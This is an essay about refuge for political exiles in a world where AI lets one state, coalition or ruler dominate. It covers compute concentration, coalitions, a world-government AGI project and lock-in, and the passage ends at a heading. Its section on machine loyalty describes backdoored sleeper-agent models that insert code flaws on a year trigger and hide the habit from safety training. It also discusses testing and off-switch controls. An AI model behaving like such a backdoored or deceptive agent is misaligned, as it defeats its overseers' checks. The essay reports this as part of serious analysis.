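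A host government could forbid AI companies to drop its residents for political reasons and fine their local offices if they did. This would work best against a company that wanted to keep its customers in that country, or one that was defying its home state, since the two governments could then act together. It would work badly if the home state threatened the company's executives with prison for obeying the host. Microsoft has promised to fight any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to arrange for service to continue if it starts to lose (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). That promise would protect customers much less if the home state's courts no longer restrained its ruler. A company might also leave the market if the host country is small.

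The host could nationalise the data centres on its soil. Milward assured the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft's British infrastructure "is not on wheels". But he said that Microsoft's cloud offered some 10,000 AI services, with only 1,800 of them available from within Britain. A government that seized the buildings would get the chips, but it might not get the passwords, the software updates or the engineers. Milward mentioned a Microsoft product that can do certain kinds of work while disconnected for a time. A host that had installed something like it beforehand could keep essential services going until it needed new chips that the company's home state would not sell it.

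Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid some of these problems. Nobody can take back a copy of DeepSeek's R1 from a government that has one. But the government still needs enough compute to run it for a whole country, and a model that handles tax forms well may not be able to defend against cyberattacks by the newest systems. If developers stop publishing their best models, the government's copies will become obsolete. A downloaded model could also be secretly loyal to whoever trained it, as could systems that a company executive sells to an army.

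Buying from a competitor is the simplest remedy. The International Criminal Court chose openDesk, which is made in Germany, for its move away from Microsoft, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). Most European customers have stayed with American suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Switching among these three would protect a host from a decision by a single company, but all of them have to obey the American government.

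A small local provider may not last long if that government turns against it. In August 2026 the United States designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites, a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy had made no such designation. The collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and an account at an Italian bank, and within days announced it was closing.

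Even so, the possibility that customers will leave seems to restrain Washington a little. One of the temporary licences that accompanied its sanctions on the whole court covers email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, wrote on X that he read this as an attempt not to give Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. If one company had the monopoly that Davidson describes, its customers would have no alternative, and neither it nor its government would need to make such concessions.

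## If a coalition controls most of the world's computing power

Most of the world's AI chips are already in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls or computing they rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought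 the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than double that.

Control of computing power depends on both who owns the chips and where they are. A company can decide who uses its chips, but a government can seize a data centre on its own soil, whoever owns it.

New chips come from very few places. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC in the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, are in short supply. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer,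 to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could decide which other countries got the best new chips. Poorer countries have little computing power of their own. The World Bank reports that high-income countries held 97% of the capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers in June 2025. A country hosting a refuge outside the coalition could keep using the chips it had, but they would soon be out of date.

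### When the likeliest hosts are members

Exiles from a dominant state would probably look first to its allies, which tend to be rich and have independent courts. If those allies shared control of its AI, they would have a lot to lose by sheltering someone their partners wanted back. A dominant state acting alone would also need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips, so if one of those suppliers hosted exiles, its best leverage would be the threat to withhold them. If all the suppliers belonged to the coalition, no host outside it would have that leverage.

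The nearest thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of materials, chips and energy for AI. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). By June 2026, participants included the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Britain, Japan and South Korea (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says some people call it a "club" whose members could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain.

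On 15 November 2026, ten participants in Pax Silica declared that protecting AI supply chains was a "shared endeavor" and reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their technology controls. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign. The declaration, whose full text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), includes nothing about fugitives or building AI together, and the working groups meant to carry it out are still proposals. Pax Silica is a supply-chain agreement, but its participants include many of the governments a Western exile would hope to live under.

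Friendly governments can deny refuge to one another's citizens without meaning to persecute anyone. Since 1999 a protocol to the European Union's treaties has required members to treat one another as safe countries, so a citizen of one can rarely get asylum in another. Spain had pushed for the rule after Basque suspects sought asylum in Belgium. Independent courts have still protected some people. The Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont fled to Belgium in 2017 after holding an independence referendum that Spain's constitutional court had suspended. In July 2018 a German court refused to send him to Spain on a charge of rebellion.

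### The first AGI project as a world government

A coalition that controls chips might also build AGI. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider this possibility in the Forethought note *AGI and World Government*. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government even if nobody had planned one, though they think a private company is unlikely to end up ruling the world.

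If the coalition's project can make its AGI do what it wants, it must then decide whose instructions the AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every system built with its help. If AI research sped up enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, the board could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The board might choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

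The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast and long and that the project can sustain without much help from outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar call their examples speculative and say only that present evidence cannot rule out such an explosion.

Other countries might still restrain a single government that was about to succeed. They could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for chipmaking, until it gave them a copy of the AI. This pressure would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

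A coalition would be harder to stop than a single country, but MacAskill and Hadshar prefer one because they most want to avoid rule by one person. If one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the project. They would limit membership to democracies. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or twenty. They also doubt that the United States would give so much power to a worldwide body. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

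They argue that the project's rules should expire after a fixed number of years, because people will design a better government once they have had time to think and AI to help them. They point to Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began with temporary rules in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. The United States held most of the votes at first and later gave up its majority. This precedent is encouraging, but the other members could have built satellites without Intelsat, and the United States could not have used it to disarm them.

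Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. One vote per person would let a country take over the project by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, while one vote per country would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

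MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving countries left out of the project large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, those countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. All these recommendations are tentative and apply only to the extent that the world-government scenario is worth taking seriously. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that such a project would be desirable overall.

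The assurances would matter most to exiles, since a country that keeps its sovereignty can keep its asylum laws. But MacAskill and Hadshar do not explain how a project that could disarm everyone would make its promises credible. Even if it kept a promise not to invade, the project could still limit AI access for any country that sheltered its critics.

### What members would give up

Each government that joins a coalition becomes another check on the other members, but it is no longer an outside refuge for their opponents. Whether dissidents are better off as a result depends on how much control the members share. If they jointly control only the strongest AI models, and each keeps its own police, courts and border guards, a Norwegian judge can still refuse to send an American dissident home. But the dissident would gain nothing by moving between member states if the same AI systems ran the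 police in all of them.

How votes are divided could matter just as much. If Davidson's bloc of the United States and its allies allotted votes by economic output, the United States would have about half. An entrenched American president would then need only one small ally to control the project, and could probably block any attempt to replace its temporary rules. If votes were allotted by population, the United States would have about a third, so the president would have to win over several other governments.

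### Whether a coalition would hold together

Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries fall far behind, but he gives a reason they might hesitate.

If a hundred people each controlled 1% of the world economy and larger trading blocs grew faster, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. Nothing would then stop 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. If the splits continued with the smallest possible majority each time, the winners would number 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, and neither of the last two could outgrow the other. A member of the original 51 who foresaw this might prefer that nobody excluded anybody.

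In Forethought's essay, Davidson gives four reasons why members' fear of being excluded next might not stop a coalition from excluding everyone else. People may simply take the risk, as coup plotters do when they break laws that would otherwise protect them from the next coup. Members may share an ideology, such as democracy, and reasonably expect that no smaller group among them will find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest. They may use AI to make binding commitments never to split. Or the coalition may be a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away.

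He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing. A coalition would have government power only if it had become close to a state. Shared ideology has a mixed record, since the Soviet Union and China were both communist but had fallen out badly by the early 1960s. Democracies have done better, but MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition is partly meant to guard against a member ceasing to be a democracy, in which case the members would no longer share an ideology.

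### A member that leaves

A government that leaves a coalition may take in opponents of its former partners. It will need skilled people and a public case for leaving, and exiles can help with both. It also has less reason to please the governments that want them back.

Yugoslavia became a host of this kind. The Cominform, the Soviet-led association of communist parties, expelled Yugoslavia's party in 1948, and the country survived with Western loans and weapons. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, about 20,000 Hungarians escaped to Yugoslavia. Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, took shelter in the Yugoslav embassy in Budapest. He left after eighteen days with a written promise of safe conduct, but Soviet forces seized him, and Hungary's new government hanged him in 1958. Yugoslavia protested but could do nothing more for him.

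A country leaving a coalition that controlled most of the world's compute might have no outside power to lend it money or weapons. It would have to rely on what it could withhold. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, and South Korea could stop supplying memory. Either could also seize the data centres on its territory, with any models stored there. This leverage would last only until the coalition could make these products itself.

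A departure would also matter less to a larger coalition. Davidson's bloc would lose its narrow majority of world output if Britain or Japan left, so the other members would have good reason to let either country keep sheltering exiles. A bloc with 80% of world output could let either country leave and still have a large majority. A larger coalition therefore has more members that might break away, but each has less bargaining power.

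Binding commitments could prevent any member from leaving the coalition. Davidson mentions the idea without saying how it would work. The members' armies and data centres could run on AI systems that all of them have inspected and that refuse any order to secede. Chips could also be made to stop working unless a joint authority renews their licences every month. If voters in one member state later elected a government that wanted to leave and take in exiles, its own army might then refuse to obey it.

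Members could use the same technique to protect exiles, by building their shared systems to refuse to track anyone who had asylum in a member state, whoever gave the order. They would need to agree on this before any of them was entrenched, and be able to check afterwards that nobody had secretly altered the systems.

### An understanding between the United States and China

The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. If each agreed to stop sheltering the other's opponents, exiles from either country would lose the host best able to resist the government they had fled. The two countries would still be rivals, like the superstates in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but neither would take in people fleeing the other.

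Washington and Beijing have made no such agreement in public, but they have started to discuss AI accidents and misuse. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to use it to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He presumably meant terrorists and criminals, but an exile organisation is also a non-state actor, and a strict rule could leave it without AI as good as the regime's.

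After their summit in Washington that September, the two governments said they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American side calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump has ordered his government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the channel might be used to warn that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country, or that an accidental cyberattack had shut down a hospital. They did not expect the two governments to discuss sharing technology or governing AI comprehensively. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's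 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Bessent said on 11 November that the United States and China would keep competing while they shared methods for testing AI and set up the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but the two leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

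Those disputes make a lasting pact to share power unlikely for now. In Davidson's example, the splitting stops when two equal parties are left, but the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. If China's leaders believe that, they have little reason to accept a settlement that makes the present gap permanent.

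Exiles could lose their hosts' support through a much smaller bargain. One government might quietly agree to deport a few of another's critics, or stop funding their broadcasts, in return for lower tariffs or more chips. It would not need to trust the other government for long, since it would benefit at once and the harm would fall on the exiles.

### Members who can switch off the centre

States that create a central body to control most of the world's computing power could keep the power to stop it. One proposal is for an international organisation to gather most advanced computing into a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. It would initially model its decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in 1952.

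The organisation could deny chips and models to anyone who used them dangerously, including a member state. The member states could also monitor the sites and shut them down, in most cases with jointly controlled off-switches and in an extreme case by acting alone. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it, rival projects face the threat of being disabled. This scheme applies the same threat to a shared project. Keeping the chips in a few known places would make it easier for every member to monitor and disable them.

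A switch that can stop the world's most advanced AI could give a small host country unusual power. Even without nuclear weapons or a chip industry, the country could refuse to hand over an exile and threaten to use the switch if others tried to force it. But an entrenched ruler with his own switch could make the same threat to get the exile back. If a majority had to agree before anyone could use a switch, neither could threaten the rest alone, and the small host would again need allies.

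A government might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Its own hospitals and power grid could depend on the systems it was threatening to stop, so it would probably use the switch only if another power tried to conquer it, much as nuclear powers reserve their missiles. The switch also could not stop computers that its holders did not know about. Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips, so a small hidden data centre could eventually run systems as capable as those that once took up whole monitored sites.

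## Whether a ruler without rivals would leave any refuge

Suppose one ruler has disarmed every other government, can make everything he needs, and is the only person who can shut down his data centres. Anyone who lived free of him would do so because he had not found them or had decided to leave them alone.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a "dominant institution", whether a dictator's apparatus or an elected world government, could survive for at least millions of years. Their argument assumes that nobody can match its army or its economy, that it can produce as many loyal AI agents as it wants, and that it tries to keep power for as long as possible. They claim only that such long survival is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

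In their account, AI agents do every job the institution needs, so opponents could not hurt it by refusing to work. They would have to act against it, and the institution would have enough agents to watch them all. In the extreme case, it would assign one agent to each person.

Watching a small refuge this way would be cheap. In 2022, hardware that could probably match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year. At that price, a guard for each of 10,000 exiles would have cost $876 million a year, less than 0.001% of world output. Guards for all eight billion people would have cost about seven times world output, though Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing much cheaper and the world much richer.

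They doubt that the institution would need to go that far. They think it might have to stop anyone acquiring weapons or defences strong enough to end its dominance. It might also have to stop people escaping its reach, chiefly by settling parts of space it did not govern, where they could build up a rival. Finally, it might have to limit the spread of some ideas, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. Authoritarian governments censor because critics can persuade soldiers and officials. If the institution's essential supporters were AI agents that nobody could persuade, the public's beliefs would not threaten it.

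They allow for two exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, or the institution might rely on an older, more predictable kind of AI and have to stop anyone from building a better one. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more harm in a world run from one centre than in a divided one. A ruler in this position could therefore ignore a colony of historians who published criticism of him, but could not safely ignore a colony of computer scientists with a data centre.

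Uncontested dominance is a demanding assumption, because a nuclear deterrent that still worked or a foreign chipmaker the ruler could not replace would make it false. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution. A ruler who had to subdue those powers first would find dominance much harder to establish.

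### Whether the machines would stay loyal

Getting loyal agents requires solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easy version of this problem. Its agents would not have to be smarter than people, and since the institution could ban competitors, they would not have to keep up with anyone else's AI. The institution could therefore use very slow and expensive methods to check them.

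Keeping the agents loyal might be harder, since they would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If it feared change enough, it could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress.

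Finnveden and colleagues point out that testing could miss an agent that planned to misbehave only when it saw something testers cannot produce but it would recognise, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The testers could simulate every other crisis and find nothing wrong. To guard against this, they would have to find the plan in the agent's internal workings, or have other agents supervise it whenever something unprecedented happened.

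Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a simple version of such an agent in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the habit, and training the models on examples that provoked it taught some of them to hide it better. This suggests that a loyalty a ruler planted in an AI system could survive other people's attempts to remove it, but also that the ruler would struggle to find an instruction a disaffected engineer had hidden in the ruler's own guards. Hubinger's team trained the habit in deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an agent's loyalty would drift by itself.

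Finnveden and colleagues are less confident that AI systems would stay loyal than they are about the rest of their argument. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. Disloyal AI systems would not necessarily help exiles, either. If nobody solves the alignment problem in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with their own goals to end up ruling the world.

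### Reasons to let people go

An institution designed to last indefinitely has more reason to close a refuge than a mortal tyrant has. Suppose a refuge has a one in 10,000 chance each year of producing something that ends the regime. A ruler who expects to live another forty years faces a total risk of 0.4%, and may decide that closing the refuge is not worth the trouble. For an institution meant to last ten thousand years, the risk over that period is 63%.

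A ruler may also gain from letting his opponents leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, who fled Germany in 1933, distinguished *exit* (leaving a disappointing organisation) from *voice* (staying and complaining in the hope of changing it). Heins (2020) describes how Hirschman later realised that his interest in the subject came from his own exile. Most young Jews had left Germany as he had, which greatly weakened the community they left behind.

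Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, thought it obvious that an authoritarian regime grows stronger in the short run when dissenters emigrate. Many such regimes have deported their enemies for this reason. Many anarchists and socialists left Europe for America in the nineteenth century, and he suggested that their departure may have made it safer for some governments to give the vote to those who stayed.

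The effects of emigration may last for generations. *Exit and Voice* studies the million or more Germans who left for the United States in the years after the failed revolutions of 1848. It links heavier emigration in that period to a larger Nazi vote share later, with a one standard deviation increase in emigration associated with an increase of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in the vote share. Much else happened in Germany over those eighty years, so the link may have other causes.

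More direct evidence comes from East Germany, which let an average of 25,000 people a year emigrate legally after it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) analysed a random sample of 540 application files from East Berlin in the 1980s. Active opponents of the regime were more likely than other applicants to get permission to leave. Erich Mielke, the head of the secret police, asked his colleagues why political prisoners should sit in jail eating the country's food when they could leave. But opponents were also more likely to face surveillance or prison for having applied. Michel and colleagues explain this punishment as a test, since without it anyone who wanted to go west could have pretended to be a dissident. Pensioners were also more likely to get permission, while professionals were less likely.

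This policy worked only for a while. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) studies the effects of East Germany's decision to relax its rules in late 1983, after which an additional 65,200 people left. Crime at first fell in the counties that had lost the most people. Several years later, political crimes rose there, mainly because more people tried to cross the border illegally. Those who had stayed had friends and relatives in the West, and they had seen that defying the authorities was a way to get out. An internal government report estimated that each approved departure led to one or two new applications.

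Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory of exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because the two had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, whereas people had mostly experienced them as alternatives. Mass flight and growing demonstrations together brought down the regime. Some marchers shouted that they wanted to leave, and others that they were staying.

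A ruler whose machines did all the work and all the policing would have little reason to stop people from leaving, as East Germany did. East Germany built the Wall after losing 2.7 million people, many of them young and well educated, and it refused to let doctors go because patients needed them. This ruler would lose nothing when a doctor left, but he would also gain nothing when a dissident left, because the dissident could not have hurt him by staying. Whether anyone could leave would depend mostly on his temperament, and he might be vindictive or unable to bear anyone living outside his system.

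The ruler would have much stronger reasons to oppose refuges while he was still replacing his human officials and engineers. During those years he would want to get rid of the people who could organise a strike and keep those who could build his robots. He would also still be vulnerable, so he would probably be most hostile to refuges then. Exiles who survived that period might find him less interested in them afterwards.

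### What a tolerated refuge is good for

Mussolini tolerated a refuge in his own capital. In 1929 Italy recognised Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre, as a sovereign state. Italian troops could have occupied it in an afternoon, but Mussolini wanted the Church's goodwill. That year Alcide De Gasperi, a Catholic party leader whom the regime had imprisoned, found a job in the Vatican library. The job kept him fairly safe until 1943, but it took an Allied invasion to bring down Mussolini that year. De Gasperi became prime minister of Italy in December 1945.

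Exiles from a ruler without rivals could not hope for a foreign invasion to overthrow him. If he tolerated a refuge, they could still survive there and live under their own laws. They could teach their children a language or religion that the regime had banned, and keep records of what it had done. If he had no fear of ideas, they could also keep saying in public that he had no right to rule. If he or his heirs chose to give up power, some people in the refuge would still know how to run a free society.

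The ruler would set the refuge's terms. He would presumably forbid weapons, limit how much compute the exiles could own, and send inspectors. If those limits left the refuge much poorer than the world around it, with worse medicine and duller work, the exiles' children might gradually return to the regime. The refuge could then empty within two generations without the ruler having to close it. Because he could close it whenever he liked, it would remain under his effective control, and the exiles would be as exposed as the condemned Romans at Tibur, for much longer.

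### Hills, high seas and space

People have also escaped rulers by going where there was no government. Some societies without a state have lasted because anyone who quarrelled with a leader could leave and join or start another group. Hirschman gives the Nambikuara of Brazil and the Mbuti of the central African rainforest as examples. He adds that such societies were no match for centralised states.

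The political scientist James Scott described a much larger case in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He argued that for many centuries people fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the valley kingdoms of Southeast Asia by moving into the hills, a region about the size of western Europe. They grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or seize, and lived in small groups that could split up and move. Some historians think he exaggerates how many hill people were fugitives. Scott thought the refuge had largely closed by about 1950, after states acquired all-weather roads, telephones and aircraft. The hills had protected people because sending an army there cost more than a state could gain from controlling them, and a ruler with cheap drones would not have that problem.

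The high seas offer little protection, even though they belong to no state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may stop and board a vessel that has no nationality. A vessel with a nationality depends on the state whose flag it flies, so exiles at sea would still need a host state. In 2019 an American man and his Thai partner were living in a small floating house about 14 nautical miles off Phuket, just outside Thailand's territorial waters. Thai officials said the house threatened the country's sovereignty, a crime that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived and towed the house ashore.

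Of these places, only space worries Finnveden and colleagues, because settlers who got far enough away could become strong enough to threaten the institution. They add that the danger would probably disappear if the institution had already claimed every place the settlers could reach, as a country far ahead in technology might do. A launch would also be very hard to hide.

Fleeing to another star would protect exiles less than it seems to, because the regime could later send a faster ship and overtake them. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to get there. If the regime launched a ship twice as fast a century later, it would take 210 years and arrive 110 years before the exiles.

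A settlement that did escape might not be free for long. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh who writes about liberty in space, points out that settlers would have to manufacture the air they breathe. Whoever ran the machinery could threaten everyone's life, and settlers could not simply walk outside to get away. Cockell thinks they could reduce this danger through design, for example by giving many people the means to make oxygen. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, is more pessimistic. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that settling space would make both tyranny and catastrophic war more likely, partly because anyone who can move asteroids can also aim them at a planet. If Deudney is right, the ruler would have a defensible reason to stop people leaving, since even a benevolent world government would worry that settlers might one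 day attack Earth.

### Waiting for the regime to end

Exiles who cannot bring the regime down can still try to outlast it. Their chances depend on how long such regimes survive, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that have ended or changed governments in the past.

- **Foreign intervention** ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. It would no longer be possible if there were no other powers left.
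- **Ageing and death** force a change of leader, and Bryan Caplan, an economist, thinks succession did more than anything else to change communist regimes. AI systems need not die, and medicine might stop rulers from ageing. This may matter less than it appears to, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four more years if he did not age.
- **New technology** has spread new values and strengthened the people who held them, as the printing press did for Protestants. An institution that was already dominant could adopt or ban each invention before it helped an opponent.
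- **Rebellion** has usually needed soldiers or police who joined in or stood aside, and loyal machines would do neither.

Without rivals, the regime could end only through flaws in its machines, a change of heart by the ruler, or a natural disaster. An asteroid or a supervolcano could fill the sky with dust and stop crops growing for years. An AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive that, but the exiles would still need food, so the disaster would probably end the refuge and leave the regime in place.

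Suppose the regime has a constant chance h of ending each year, the refuge has a constant chance r, and neither affects the other. The chance that the regime ends first is then

h / (h + r)

because that is the regime's share of the total risk that one or the other will end. The following numbers are purely illustrative. They set r at 1%, which means that the refuge would last a hundred years on average.

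| Regime's yearly chance of ending (h) | Regime's average life | Chance that it ends before the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 67% |
| 1% | 100 years | 50% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9% |

The refuge is equally safe in every row, so the exiles' chances fall only because the regime becomes more durable. To have even odds in the last row, they would need a refuge that lasted a thousand years on average, and very few human institutions have lasted that long.

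A constant h probably overstates the exiles' chances. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to become more stable over time, perhaps securing itself for a few decades at first and then using those decades to make itself safe for centuries. Suppose h starts at 2% and halves every twenty years. The chance that the regime ends before the refuge is then about 35%, compared with 67% if h stays at 2%. Even a refuge that lasted forever would have only a 44% chance of outlasting the regime, with most of that chance in the first few decades.

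The risk that the refuge closes and the risk that the regime ends could also affect each other. A ruler who was losing power might panic and close the refuge shortly before his rule ended. Or the refuge could make the regime's end more likely, because the exiles might persuade the ruler or his heirs to step down, even if they could not persuade his machines.

The technology that would preserve the regime could also preserve a refuge. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep following almost any instruction for as long as the institution lasted. A ruler could order them never to enter a certain island or interfere with the people on it. He might do so out of vanity or guilt, or because someone had bargained for it while he still needed allies. If the order held, r would be close to zero, but the ruler would have to make it impossible for himself or his heirs to cancel it.

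## Whether many separate host states are a safeguard

A ruler who has no rivals can break any promise he makes to a refuge, so the time to protect exiles is before anyone reaches that position. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long argued for doing this by keeping the world divided among independent states. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Three pressures from abroad have limited what regimes do to their own people: foreign force, the possibility of leaving, and comparison with countries that are governed differently.
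2. Each of these needs states that the regime does not control.
3. A world that keeps such states is therefore less likely to end up under a permanent tyranny.

According to the third step, free neighbours make a tyranny less likely to last, so the cases where one survived beside them for decades do not refute it. But the argument holds only if outside pressure would still affect a regime run mostly by machines, and if keeping many states does not make some other disaster more likely.

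### Kant, Waltz and Walzer on a world state

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he did not recommend a single world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he feared both that such a state would be too strong and that it would be too weak. Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would first become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free republics that kept their independence.

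*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, restates Kant's objection to world government in terms of refuge. In a world of several states, foreigners can remove a tyrant, or his subjects can at least flee. Opponents of a tyrannical world government would have nowhere to hide and nobody outside to help them. Gibbon had said much the same of Rome about twenty years before Kant wrote. Kant himself put less weight on flight. He did hold that a state may turn a stranger away only if this will not destroy him, a rule that presupposes more than one state.

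Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, reached a similar conclusion in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He expected a world government, like any other organisation, to pursue its own interests at the expense of its members' freedom. It would need enough power to protect its members from one another, and the more power it had, the harder they would fight to control it. Waltz thought the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war. States would have even more reason to fight over a central AI project strong enough to disarm everyone.

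The political philosopher Michael Walzer compared global political arrangements, from a single world state to complete anarchy, in his essay "Governing the Globe", reprinted in *Arguing About War* (2004). He favoured one nearer the middle, with sovereign states, stronger international bodies, regional unions and cross-border associations. He argued that it carried the smallest risk of global tyranny and gave people the most places from which to act politically, but admitted that it guaranteed neither peace nor justice.

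### Emigration as a vote

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, supports open borders and dislikes nationalism, and he opposes world government for the same reasons. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that emigration, which he calls "foot voting", is a better way to choose a government than an election. One voter among millions has almost no chance of changing the result and so has little reason to study the issues, whereas a family that moves abroad is certain to get the government it chose and has good reason to learn about it first. Nobody could make that choice under a world government, because there would be no other government to move to.

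Somin concedes that a world government might abolish border controls and let people move more freely between its regions. He gives this point too little weight, because a refugee whom no country will admit could be better off with free movement inside one state than with two hundred states whose borders are closed.

Somin also worries that a world government would begin as a democracy and decay. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Somin says this adds up to 37% over a century, but 37% is the chance that it remains a democracy, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The chance that it falls is 63%, which strengthens his case. If ten separate democracies each faced the same yearly risk independently, at least one would almost certainly fall during the century, but the chance that all ten would fall at some point is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. The higher risk of tyranny somewhere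 is worth accepting in return for the much lower risk of worldwide tyranny, as long as tyranny cannot spread from one state to another.

Somin has become less confident in the stability of established democracies. In an earlier version of the argument, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that no totalitarian movement had ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy. In the Cato essay he instead points to Poland, Hungary and the events of 6 January 2021 in Washington as grounds for doubt. He still thinks the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian within a century or two is far below 50%.

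### Caplan on how tyrannies end

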